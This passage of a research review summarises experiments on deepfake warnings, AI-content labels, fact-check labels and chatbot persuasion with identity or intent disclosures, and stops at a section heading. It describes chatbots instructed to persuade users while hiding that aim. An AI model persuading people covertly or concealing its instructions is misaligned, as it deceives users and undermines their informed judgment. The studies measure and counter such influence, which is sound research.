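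Thorson argues that these echoes can arise automatically or through deliberate reasoning. In the automatic case, the claim makes people dislike a candidate, and they still do after they stop believing it. In the deliberate case, someone may reason that a candidate who attracts such an allegation has probably done something else wrong. The automatic kind is close to an effect Harris suggests, in which viewers may keep associating a person with a video they know is fake.

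van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, offer a related account based on two experiments. People who hear that someone behaved badly quickly infer what kind of person he is, and that inference can outlast the claim behind it. Someone who reads that a treasurer stole from a charity may decide that he is greedy, and learning that he stole nothing doesn't necessarily change that opinion.

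### When the person's reputation recovers

Belief echoes do not always occur. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he?*, note that in Thorson's experiment with the felon's donation, the effect appeared only when the candidate belonged to the party the participant opposed.

In three experiments, people received 27 statements about a man called John. Most were dull, such as that he likes singing in the car, but one was damaging, such as that he had had an affair with his best friend's wife or had kicked his dog hard in the head. Some participants later read an explicit retraction, and at the end everyone rated how likeable John was. In one experiment, the retracted claim still lowered people's opinion of him. In the other two, people who read the retraction rated John much like those who had never read the claim. An earlier study, about a student who had supposedly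 slapped his girlfriend, also found that people's opinion of him recovered fully after a retraction.

Mickelberg and colleagues suggest that a retracted claim may persist when it fits something people already believe. A partisan, for example, may already think that politicians on the other side are corrupt. In another experiment they cite, a retracted diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression continued to affect how people judged a patient, which would fit existing prejudice about mental illness. Readers are unlikely to have strong views about any group John belongs to. Their suggestion would explain the pattern, but they pose it as a question for future research. If they are right, a label on a deepfake might restore a stranger's reputation more fully than that of a woman viewers already despise.

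### Fact-checkers' warning labels

The best evidence that labels can work comes from social media. When professional fact-checkers judge a post false or misleading, the platform can add a warning, which is a kind of harm label.

*Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) addresses the worry that such labels fail, or even backfire, among this group. Martel and Rand first surveyed 1,000 people to check that their measure of trust was sound. They then combined 21 experiments in which a total of 14,133 participants judged true and false news posts. Participants were randomly assigned to see either no warnings or warnings on a high proportion of the false posts.

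On average, the warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. The effects were smaller among people with less trust in fact-checkers, but even among those with the least trust, belief fell by 12.9% and willingness to share by 16.7%. The warnings therefore do not seem to backfire in general. They may work on people who distrust fact-checkers because a label makes them think harder about the headline, or because they don't want others to see them endorsing something marked false. Some people who say they distrust fact-checkers may also be repeating their party's position more than expressing a firm conviction.

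Labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% compared with unlabelled posts. They probably removed a larger share of the posts' effect on belief, because some people would believe a headline's claim without ever seeing the post. The experiments didn't measure that share, since they compared labelled posts only with unlabelled ones.

Reduced sharing could help someone whom a labelled post defames, even if the label changes nobody's opinion of her, because fewer people would see the post. However, these warnings were on false news, and learning that a story is false gives people an obvious reason not to share it. Learning that a sexual deepfake is fake may not deter people who share it to humiliate someone.

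### Labels on retouched photographs

Experiments with fashion photographs can test whether disclaimers prevent a harm that may not depend on deception. Retouched pictures of very thin models can make women less satisfied with their own bodies. If this happens because women compare themselves with bodies they think are real, a notice that the picture was retouched should help. Israel, France and Norway have passed laws requiring such notices on some retouched advertising images.

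*A systematic review on the effects of media disclaimers*, by psychologists Sarah McComb and Jennifer Mills, examined experiments published before 22 February 2019. According to York University's *Some disclaimers may even harm at-risk women*, the review covered 15 experiments and concluded that disclaimers did not reduce women's body dissatisfaction after they saw images of thin models. Some disclaimers increased it among women who were already at risk. According to Mills, the image affects how a woman thinks her body should look, and knowing that it isn't real doesn't reverse this.

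The wording of a disclaimer can make matters worse. In Medical Xpress' *Disclaimers on retouched photos don't solve problem of negative body image* (2019), Mills explains that an overly specific disclaimer draws attention to the unrealistic part of the model's body, and women still want to look like her. For example, a notice that the photographer lengthened the model's legs can lead women to look at her legs.

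The result has at least two other possible explanations. Some women may not have noticed the disclaimers or taken them in, which would show only that the labels were poor. Or women may already have assumed that fashion photographs are retouched, so they learned nothing new from the disclaimers. That would support the view that this harm doesn't depend on deception, because the pictures would be affecting women who were never fooled.

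These results give lawmakers little reason to expect that a disclaimer on a retouched advertisement will protect the women who see it, and a detailed disclaimer carries some risk of harming the most vulnerable. Requiring disclaimers might still be useful if advertisers would rather stop retouching than print them. Experiments that show people a picture with or without a disclaimer can't measure that effect, because the researchers have already chosen the picture. Measuring it would require evidence of what advertisers publish before and after a law takes effect.

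### From corrected claims to AI content

AI labels may work better than the retractions in these experiments because they can appear earlier. A student in the warehouse experiment first accepted that there was paint in the closet and then had to give up that belief, whereas someone who sees a prominent label at the start of a video may never form the false belief. The evidence on advance warnings and on early knowledge of the source also supports this. But a label added after a video has spread is a late correction for everyone who has already watched it.

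A retraction identifies a claim as false, and a fact-checker's warning comes close to doing so, but an "AI-generated" label on a picture of a flooded street doesn't establish whether the street flooded. The large effects of detailed corrections, and Martel and Rand's results, are therefore better evidence for harm labels than for process labels. The mental-model experiments suggest that labels should also state what actually happened when this is known, for example that the street was dry that day.

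Most of this research uses written stories or headlines. A realistic video of a person may leave a stronger impression than a sentence about them. Researchers have since tested the continued influence of deepfakes.

The experiments also provide little evidence about harm to the person the content is about. Johnson and Seifert measured inferences about a fire, and Martel and Rand measured belief and sharing. Thorson, and Mickelberg and colleagues, came closer by measuring what people thought of a person, but that person was fictional. Their results suggest that whether a label can repair a reputation depends on who the person is and what people already think of them. The studies of retouched photographs measured the feelings of the women looking at the pictures, not those of the models in them.

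## Experiments with labelled deepfakes, AI images and AI news

Warning people that a video is a deepfake usually reduces its influence but doesn't eliminate it. In one experiment, a warning roughly halved the effect of a fake confession, and many viewers who accepted that the confession was fake still treated it as evidence. Labels on AI images and AI-written news also tend to reduce belief slightly, but these labels can make people more trusting of false content that has no label.

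### A fake confession

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments to test whether a deepfake still influences people who know it is a deepfake.

In the first two experiments, American participants read a brief introduction to John Carter, a fictional local government official. They then watched a one-minute video, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, in which Carter admits to taking a bribe. Clark and Lewandowsky recorded an actor performing the scene, then made the deepfake by replacing his face with another actor's. For the control group, they covered the incriminating words in the real recording with noise from a slot machine.

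Before the video, some participants read a specific warning that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others read a generic one, "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". A short explanation of deepfakes followed both. Participants later rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), and explained their answer in their own words. They used the same scale to rate whether the video was a deepfake. The midpoint, 0, meant "impossible to say". That is the sensible answer about Carter's guilt for anyone who knows only that somebody faked his confession.

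The first experiment compared 100 people who saw the control video with 75 who saw the deepfake after the specific warning. The warned group rated Carter's guilt at 0.87 on average, compared with −0.40 in the control group, and thought him less suitable for public office. In the warned group, 53% judged him guilty and cited the video's content, compared with 12% of the control group. Nobody in this experiment saw the deepfake without a warning, so it can't show how much the warning helped.

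For the second experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky divided 275 people into seven groups.

| Video | Warning | Judged Carter guilty because of the video | Average guilt rating | Average rating of whether the video was fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 10.4% | −0.29 | 0.00 |
| Deepfake | None | 86.5% | 2.14 | 0.27 |
| Deepfake | Generic | 62.5% | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Deepfake | Specific | 47.1% | 0.62 | 1.88 |
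| Real | None | 89.7% | 2.18 | 0.33 |
| Real | Generic | 82.1% | 1.49 | −0.18 |
| Real | Specific | 65.8% | 1.29 | 0.97 |

Without a warning, 86.5% of those who saw the deepfake judged Carter guilty because of it. The specific warning reduced this to 47.1%, against a baseline of 10.4%, so it removed about 52% of the effect ((86.5 − 47.1) ÷ (86.5 − 10.4)). The average guilt ratings give a higher figure of about 63% ((2.14 − 0.62) ÷ (2.14 + 0.29)). The two figures can differ partly because a viewer who moves from "definitely" to "maybe" guilty lowers the average but still counts as judging Carter guilty.

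Both figures are imprecise because each group had only 34 to 48 people. A rough 95% confidence interval for the 52% runs from about 28% to 76%. The warning clearly reduced the effect without eliminating it, but the experiment can't establish whether it removed a third of the effect or three-quarters.

The generic warning reduced the average guilt rating almost as much as the specific one did, but people who read it were no more likely to think that the deepfake was fake. It also reduced the rating for the real confession, from 2.18 to 1.49. It seems to have made people doubt video in general, and Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding such warnings.

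The third experiment tested a video on 223 people in the UK in which Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer, confesses to her followers that somebody saw her eating meat. This time the deepfake was fully AI-generated, by a model trained on three minutes of footage of an actor. Without a warning, 87.5% of viewers believed the confession because of the video, compared with 56.0% after the specific warning. There was no control video, so the share of the deepfake's effect that the warning removed is uncertain. It must be at least 36%, which assumes that nobody would have believed the confession without the deepfake.

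### Viewers who believed the warning

Some of the warned viewers probably did not believe the warning, which could explain why the video influenced them. But Clark and Lewandowsky also looked separately at people who said the video was fake. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned viewers said so, and 28 of those 52 (54%) still judged Carter guilty because of what he said in it. The figure for the second experiment was 21 of 47 (45%), although that group mixes people who read the specific warning with people who read the generic one. In the third, 15 of 30 (50%) still judged Palmer guilty because of what he said in the video.

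These viewers are not a random sample, because they were selected by an answer they gave after the warning. People who were already sceptical of the confession may have been readier to call the video fake, which would make the group look less influenced than a typical viewer who accepted the warning. But the group also includes people who answered only "maybe yes" when asked whether the video was fake, and some of them may have used the confession because they thought it could be real. The comparison between 86.5% and 47.1% avoids both problems, because the warning was randomly assigned.

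A more serious difficulty is that Carter is fictional, so some participants may have taken the deepfaked confession as part of a story. People watching a crime film conclude that a character is guilty even though they know the actor has done nothing. Clark and Lewandowsky found no sign of this confusion in the participants' written explanations, but accept that they can't rule it out. The confusion might explain why, in the first experiment, viewers who said that the video was fake gave the same average guilt rating as the warned group as a whole (0.87). If they were judging a character in a story, knowing that the video was fake would not have changed their rating.

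The written explanations also suggest that many people did not rely much on the warning. Of the 30 warned viewers in the third experiment who thought Palmer's video was fake, 24 pointed to something in the video itself, such as a visual defect, and only six mentioned the warning. Better deepfakes will have fewer defects, so viewers may have less evidence besides the warning that a video is fake.

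### A fake accusation

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, including Clark and Lewandowsky, followed this up with two much larger experiments in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026). Each had 1,250 participants in the UK, about 250 per group.

Participants read a briefing about a hit-and-run crash that left a woman with broken ribs and a head injury. It quoted a local politician, Christian Whittaker, complaining about the state of the road, but did not implicate him in the crash. A control group read only the briefing. The other participants then watched a deepfake podcast clip in which a woman said she had seen Whittaker driving the car. Whittaker, whom the clip might harm, did not appear in it.

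The warning was stronger than most real labels. It appeared alone on the screen for at least five seconds and included the words "the content is likely to be false", which makes it a harm label as well as a process label. It substantially lowered ratings of Whittaker's guilt in both experiments, but warned viewers still thought him guiltier than the control group did.

The first experiment also varied the woman's accent. Viewers were slightly more likely to blame Whittaker, and less likely to think the video was fake, when she had an Indian accent than when she had a British one. Spearing and colleagues had expected the Indian accent to weaken the accusation, because listeners often find speakers with foreign accents less credible. One tentative explanation is that British listeners hear flaws more easily in an artificial British voice.

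In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeker with old fraud convictions. Compared with the doctor introduction and no warning, the unflattering introduction and the warning together reduced the video's effect by about half. The published test statistics imply that the warning alone reduced it by about a third. That estimate is near the bottom of the range for Clark and Lewandowsky's 52%. It is more precise because the groups were larger, but it concerns an accusation rather than a confession.

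Discrediting the witness would be a poor remedy in practice. The woman in a deepfake never made the accusation, so attacking her character could harm a second innocent person. Spearing and colleagues raise this problem and say they wanted to understand how people process warnings, not to recommend the tactic.

They were somewhat surprised that so much of the accusation survived, because corrections often completely repair people's impressions of a person, as in two of the experiments about John. They suggest that, because participants had no other suspect, the accusation filled a gap in their explanation of events, much like the paint and gas in the warehouse fire.

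### Deepfakes of real politicians

Michael Hameleers and three colleagues tested how deepfakes affect the reputations of real politicians in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). More than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands took part in 2021, answering questions three times over a week, according to Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026).

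The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic Speaker of the House, sympathising with the rioters who had broken into the Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme speech against immigrants. Other participants saw a real speech. Some read general advice on spotting false news before watching, and others read a fact-check right afterwards.

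Viewers found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine speeches, but their opinions of Pelosi and Buma fell anyway. The fact-checks made viewers even less likely to believe the footage but did nothing to restore the politicians' reputations. The general advice had almost no effect on whether viewers believed the footage or on what they thought of the politicians.

The damage was greatest among the politicians' own supporters, because people who already disliked them could not think much less of them. This complicates the suggestion that a discredited claim survives best when it fits what people already think. Pelosi's supporters had good reason to reject the video, yet they seem to have liked her less after seeing it.

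Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week, but these participants saw the video only once or twice in a survey, and in a real campaign opponents could keep reposting it. Among the Americans, a second viewing lowered opinions of Pelosi further without making the video more believable. The speeches were also very out of character and the videos had minor visual glitches, so a subtler fake might fool more people, though it is harder to predict whether it would do more lasting damage.

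Fact-checks performed much better in another experiment. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (2025) reports that, among 2,085 participants, fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially damaged an innocent politician's reputation, affecting people's attitudes, emotions and voting intentions. A journalistic fact-check greatly reduced these effects and sometimes eliminated them.

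The kind of fake may explain the difference. A scandal is a factual charge, so a fact-check can refute it by showing that nothing happened, but an ugly speech may leave a feeling about the speaker that doesn't depend on any one fact. This is only a guess, because no experiment has compared the two using the same politician and the same fact-check.

The scandal videos did about the same damage whether their makers used AI or conventional editing, so a process label, which discloses the use of AI, would miss the harm from conventionally edited videos.

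### Process labels compared with harm labels

Even on AI-generated images, harm labels may work better than process labels. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two types in two experiments with 7,579 Americans in total. Each participant saw one social media post, with or without a label. Every post contained an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading.

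In the first experiment, the labels had different wording but much the same design and position. An "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the post's main claim by 0.14 standard deviations, a "false" label by 0.23 and a "manipulated" label by 0.27. All three effects are small, and only the "manipulated" label reduced belief reliably more than the "AI-generated" one.

In the second experiment, Wittenberg and colleagues separately varied whether a label said that an image was AI-generated (the process message) and whether it said that the image could mislead people (the harm message). A label with both messages reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations, the largest effect on belief that they report for any label. Neither message strengthened the other's effect, so the combination seems to work better because it gives people two reasons for doubt.

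The labels differed more in their effect on sharing. The "AI-generated" label made almost no difference to whether people said they would share the post (reductions of 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations in the two experiments, neither distinguishable from zero), and it had no detectable effect on liking or commenting. In the first experiment, the other three labels reduced people's willingness to share and like the posts. The effects on engagement were smaller in the second experiment, and many were no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the advantage of harm labels is less certain than the first experiment suggests.

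People share posts for reasons other than believing them. For example, an amusing picture of a politician is still amusing with an AI label. Wittenberg and colleagues also asked people what they would do and did not observe their behaviour, so the effect on real sharing could differ.

Neither experiment included people who had never seen the post, so the share of its effect that the labels removed is unknown. The results may also understate the effect of a prominent label, because these labels were small banners below the image and some participants said they had missed them at first. But people scrolling through a busy feed would probably miss such labels more often.

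Participants in both experiments said every type of label helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true. They misunderstood the "AI-generated" label, which doesn't indicate whether content is true. This was harmless here because all the posts were misleading, but it becomes a problem when someone uses AI to illustrate a true story.

A more detailed process label does not necessarily solve this. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes a system that lets creators attach their source images and prompts to a picture and mark the regions that AI altered. In a small study, 15 viewers used these records to assess posts about a conflict between the United States and Iran. They often thought well of the disclosure but did not trust what the picture showed.

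### AI labels on news and science posts

Labels on text also reduce belief in it, even when it is accurate. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) tested this in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, using a random sample of 3,861 adults in Great Britain. Random sampling makes their results easier to generalise than those of most labelling experiments, which rely on people who sign up for online surveys.

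All participants read an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an AI icon and a line attributing the report to ChatGPT. These readers rated the article 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale than the other half did, and were slightly less interested in learning about the policy. Their support for the policy was no different, and they were no more worried about misinformation online.

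The label made readers think less of the article but did not noticeably change their support for the policy. Everyone read the article before giving an opinion, so this finding doesn't show whether the article persuaded either group.

Unfamiliarity with AI may explain part of the loss in perceived accuracy. Wang and colleagues gave half of the participants a short introduction to generative AI before the article. Those who read it distrusted the labelled version less, although the researchers had expected them to distrust it more. The results imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points among people who had not read the introduction and by about 0.08 among those who had. The survey took place in mid-2024, when about half of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, so the loss could well be smaller now.

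More worryingly, an AI label in a Chinese experiment made correct posts less credible and false posts more credible. Lin and Zhang, in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, had 433 people rate eight AI-written posts about food safety and disease prevention, in the style of the social network Weibo. Half were correct and half repeated rumours that experts had debunked. The label was a red notice at the top, stating that the post "was detected as being generated by AI".

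The notice doesn't seem to have made people check the posts more carefully or simply distrust them all, since either reaction should have made the false posts less credible. Lin and Zhang had chosen false posts that people found fairly implausible and correct ones they found fairly convincing. The notice may have made readers less sure of their first impressions, which would pull both sets of ratings towards the middle. The study used only four false posts, so the result needs repeating before anyone concludes that AI labels generally make health rumours more believable.

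It also conflicts with an experiment by Altay and Gilardi (2024), in which people trusted news headlines less when they carried an AI label, whether the headlines were true or false. Participants assumed that AI had written the whole story without human involvement, so a newspaper that uses AI for a small part of its work might lose more trust from an "AI-generated" label than the facts justify. Schilke and Reimann found in 13 experiments that people who disclosed their use of AI were also trusted less, which gives honest users some reason not to disclose it.

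### Effects on content without a label

Experiments that use only false AI images can't detect harm to true posts or to unlabelled posts. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) looked for both in a survey that showed 1,354 people in the United States and the EU a series of news-like posts. Each post made a true or false claim and had an AI-generated or human-made image.

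One group saw no labels. A second saw an "AI-generated" label on every AI image. A third saw the label missing from some AI images and wrongly placed on some human-made ones. The main analysis compared the first group with the other two combined.

| Image | Claim | Change in correct judgments when some posts had labels |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | Up about 3 percentage points |
| AI-generated | True | Down about 5 percentage points |
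| Human-made | False | Down about 3 percentage points |
| Human-made | True | No detectable change |

The figure in the first row is the increase from 82.1% to 84.9% that Höltervennhoff and colleagues report. The figures in the next two rows are approximations from their statistical model's coefficients. The labels did what lawmakers want in the first case, but people also became more doubtful of true claims with AI images and more trusting of false claims with human-made images.

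This pattern suggests that people took a label as a sign of falsehood and its absence as a sign of truth. If the labels had made them examine the claims more closely, their judgments should have improved for all the posts, or at least for all the labelled ones.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues also measured sensitivity, which is how well people can tell true claims from false ones regardless of how trusting they are in general. The formula is

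sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the proportion of true claims that a person accepts, F is the proportion of false claims that the person accepts, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Someone who accepts true and false claims equally often scores zero. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. The difference is small and only just statistically significant, but it is in the wrong direction for a measure meant to protect people from misinformation.

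In *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth* (Koltermann, 2026), Höltervennhoff suggests that labels make people "more cautious, but not necessarily more accurate". The survey supports the point about accuracy better than the point about caution, because people's general tendency to reject claims did not change significantly. They seem to have moved their doubts from unlabelled posts to labelled ones.

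This helps anyone who can avoid a label. Someone who posts a genuine photograph of an old riot and says it was taken yesterday needs no AI label, and may gain credibility from the labels on other people's posts. Höltervennhoff and colleagues think AI fakes that escape labelling gain credibility in the same way, though their evidence for this is less direct. People judged false claims with AI images less accurately when some of the labels were missing than when all were present, but the lack of a warning on the unlabelled images could explain this by itself.

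Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover from labelled to unlabelled headlines, so the effect may be specific to images. The mix of posts could also matter, since half of the images in the survey were AI-generated and half of the claims were false. People who rarely see a label might draw no conclusion from its absence.

About three-quarters of the participants who saw labels still wanted them on real platforms, and 58% thought the labels had influenced their decisions. This support is a fair reason to keep labels and explain them better, though it doesn't show that the labels improved participants' judgment. Most people would presumably like to know that an image is AI-generated even if it illustrates a true story.

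### Real footage dismissed as fake

A label can also be wrong. When Clark and Lewandowsky put the specific warning on Carter's real confession, the share of viewers who judged him guilty because of the confession fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. By the same calculation as before, the false warning removed about 30% of the effect of genuine evidence. The warning had much less effect on Palmer's real confession, which convinced 83.3% of viewers without it and 78.9% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

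So a false deepfake label can sometimes help a guilty person, but it doesn't make most people ignore what they have seen. People's reluctance to disregard what they saw also limits the effect of accurate warnings.

General warnings about deepfakes can also make people distrust real content, even when nothing is mislabelled. The generic warning weakened Carter's real confession, and Clark and Lewandowsky cite an experiment by Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow in which educational warnings failed to reduce deception but made people distrust real videos. Spearing and colleagues found that even a specific warning made viewers less willing to trust the voiceover that introduced the witness. Wang and colleagues' label, however, did not increase general concern about misinformation. A label attached to one article seems less likely to make people cynical than a warning about deepfakes in general.

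Politicians can call a real recording fake whether or not it has a label. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports evidence from several studies that public figures across the political spectrum can gain support by falsely claiming that a real scandal is fake, an effect known as the liar's dividend. The tactic was less convincing against video than against written reports, so people still gave video some extra weight. More realistic deepfakes may have made such denials easier to believe since the article was written in May 2024.

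## Persuasion experiments in which people know an AI is speaking

On most of the topics tested, people find an argument about as persuasive when they know it comes from an AI as when they don't. They resist it more if they also learn that someone has instructed the AI to change their minds. In the one experiment that compared the two disclosures directly, telling people that a chatbot was an AI made no meaningful difference to its influence, but also telling them that it was instructed to persuade them roughly halved that influence.

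### Written arguments with an AI label

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read an argument about one of four policies. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the arguments, and the researchers edited them only to correct factual errors, according to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025). One was titled "College athletes should be paid salaries", and the others concerned geoengineering, imported medicines and the legal liability of social media platforms. Few people have firm opinions on these topics, so the arguments could change some minds, which was necessary to test whether a label reduces persuasion.

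Researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written the argument, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The argument moved support for the policy by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the readers who saw a label, 92.0% believed it. Only 31% of those without a label thought an AI was the author, so the AI label gave many readers new information. But the argument was about as persuasive with the AI label as with no label (a difference of 0.11 points) or with the human label (1.04 points), and neither difference was statistically significant. The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the argument was or whether they would share it. Older participants were a partial exception, reacting less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

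A non-significant difference is fairly weak evidence of no difference, because a small experiment can easily miss a real one. Based on the confidence interval, the AI label could plausibly have made the argument anywhere from 1.73 points less persuasive to 1.96 points more persuasive than no label. At the lower end, it would have removed about 18% of the average shift (1.73 ÷ 9.74). A large effect is therefore unlikely, but Gallegos and colleagues accept that they may have missed a small one. They also called the AI an "expert", which may have offset some of the distrust that a plain "AI-generated" label would cause.

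An equivalence test deals with the problem more directly. Researchers decide in advance how big a difference would have to be to matter, then test whether the data rule out a difference that big in either direction. If they do, that is positive evidence that the two conditions are practically the same.

### Disclosing identity and disclosing intent

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, ran an equivalence test on a live chatbot. In the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect, 1,500 UK adults each rated a policy, discussed it with the chatbot for two to six rounds, and rated it again. The chatbot had instructions to argue for the policy with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. These instructions and the 60 policies came from a much larger study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues'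 *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Rauchfleisch and Jungherr mostly chose policies on which chatbots had already shifted opinion substantially, so that there would be a persuasive effect for a notice to reduce.

The chatbot worked the same way for everyone and had no information about which notice a participant had seen. One group saw no notice. A second group had to spend at least ten seconds on a card that carried the EU's "AI generated" badge and said they were about to talk to an AI chatbot and not a person. A banner repeated this throughout the chat. The third group saw the same card with an intent disclosure added. The disclosure said "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions and stated that these included hiding its aim.

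| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position | Share of the effect removed |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points | – |
| AI-identity notice | 13.1 points | About zero (−4%) |
| AI-identity notice and intent disclosure | 6.3 points | 50% |

The 50% is (12.6 − 6.3) ÷ (12.6 − 0). The zero assumes that ratings would not have moved without a persuasive chatbot, which is unknown because every group talked to one. The assumption seems reasonable. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) measured a change of only 0.82 points in a control group that had no persuasive chat, although their topic was different. If support would have risen by two points anyway, the intent disclosure removed 59% of the effect. Sampling error creates more uncertainty. After adjusting for people's starting positions, Rauchfleisch and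 Jungherr estimate that the intent disclosure reduced the shift by 6.77 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.36 to 9.19, or about 35% to 73% of the 12.6 points.

For the AI-identity notice, the researchers had decided in advance that a difference of less than 3.7 points in either direction would count as practically no difference. The adjusted estimate was 0.06 points more persuasion with the notice, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.97 points less to 2.08 points more, well inside those bounds. The bounds are fairly wide, since a notice that reduced the shift by 3.7 points would have removed 29% of it, but the interval suggests that the true reduction is no more than about 16%.

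The notice probably failed because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, including the one that saw no notice, 98–99% of participants said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of the group without a notice remembered seeing an AI label. So the experiment shows that an AI-identity notice does little for people who already know, but it didn't test what the notice would do for someone who thought a person was replying.

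The intent disclosure did give people new information, and they seem to have used it. They were more aware that the chatbot was trying to influence them, and they reported looking for flaws in its arguments more often. In the chats, 15.5% openly disagreed with it at least once, compared with 7.1% of those without a notice. They also thought less of the campaign the chatbot supposedly worked for and wanted it penalized more heavily. They did not cut the conversation short, but the researchers required everyone to complete two rounds. People who received such a message from a real campaign might not reply at all.

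Some influence therefore does depend on hiding the chatbot's purpose, rather than its identity. It is less clear which part of the disclosure mattered most, because participants learned the chatbot's aim, its method and its instructions to hide that aim from a single card. The instructions to hide the aim could make anyone suspicious. Some participants may also have been reluctant to admit that a chatbot had changed their minds just after reading that it would try. The effect could fade as people get used to such notices, and outside an experiment, an operator could lie about the chatbot's instructions.

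### When people think they are talking to a person

Other experiments have tested whether the speaker's identity matters by misleading people about it. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. GPT-4o then argued against it for two rounds. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between participants told "AI" and those told "expert".

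Boissin and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two models predict the data. It favoured, by about 500,000 to 1, a model in which neither the speaker's supposed identity nor a human-like style mattered. But the rival model had six extra terms, and Bayes factors generally penalise terms that explain little, so this ratio doesn't measure the evidence about identity alone. The deception was also incomplete, since only 45% of the expert group wrote comments showing that they thought they had talked to a human, and 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

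These findings fit earlier research. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites Huang and Wang's 2023 meta-analysis of 121 experiments, which found that AI and human communicators did not differ in how much they influenced people's attitudes or behaviour, though AI had less effect on what people intended to do.

Ballot and colleagues found that a chatbot was less persuasive when people knew it was an AI. Participants debated a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 with a chatbot that the researchers described either as an AI or as a human, such as a journalist. The researchers had expected people to be more open to an AI because losing an argument to a machine would be less embarrassing. Instead, compared with the control group, confidence in the theory fell by 7.88 points among people told they were talking to an AI and by 13.76 points among those told they were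 talking to a human. The drop was therefore about 43% smaller when people knew they were talking to an AI.

The true figure may be somewhat lower, because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and doubters may be harder to persuade in general. This is less of a concern because they found no difference in initial belief, age or education between those people and the rest. They suggest that their result differs from Boissin and colleagues' because people may care more about who is speaking when the subject is their own health, and may have become warier of chatbots since the earlier experiment. Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, which seems to explain part of the gap.

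An AI-identity notice can reduce persuasion, at least on some topics, when users would otherwise believe they were talking to a person. When the AI was arguing against a false conspiracy theory, the notice would have done harm by leaving more people believing the theory.

### Warnings about motives and bias

A much vaguer warning than Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's may work nearly as well. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Before a political conversation with a chatbot, some participants read that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. This general warning did not say that the chatbot they would talk to had such instructions. In the second experiment, another group also read which way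 the chatbot would argue. Together, the warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48.1%, and naming the direction made no significant difference.

The 48% figure is uncertain. The chatbots argued against people's initial positions, and people who give a fairly extreme answer tend to give a more moderate one when asked again. Some of the measured change was probably this drift, in which case the warnings removed more than 48% of the real persuasion. The percentage also depends on how the researchers average across topics. The warnings reduced the shift by an average of 2.06 points, compared with an average shift of 8.42 points without them, which would be only about a quarter. Either way, the warnings did reduce persuasion, and people's general trust in generative AI did not fall significantly.

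Warning people that a chatbot is politically biased can also make it less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to correct 2,144 Americans' misconceptions about economics, such as the idea that a government's budget works like a household's. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message, which added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party, reduced the corrective effect by 28%. Warned participants wrote and argued more, as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Most of the persuasion survived, but the warning reduced agreement with mainstream economists, so a warning about bias can make people more resistant without making them better informed.

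### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

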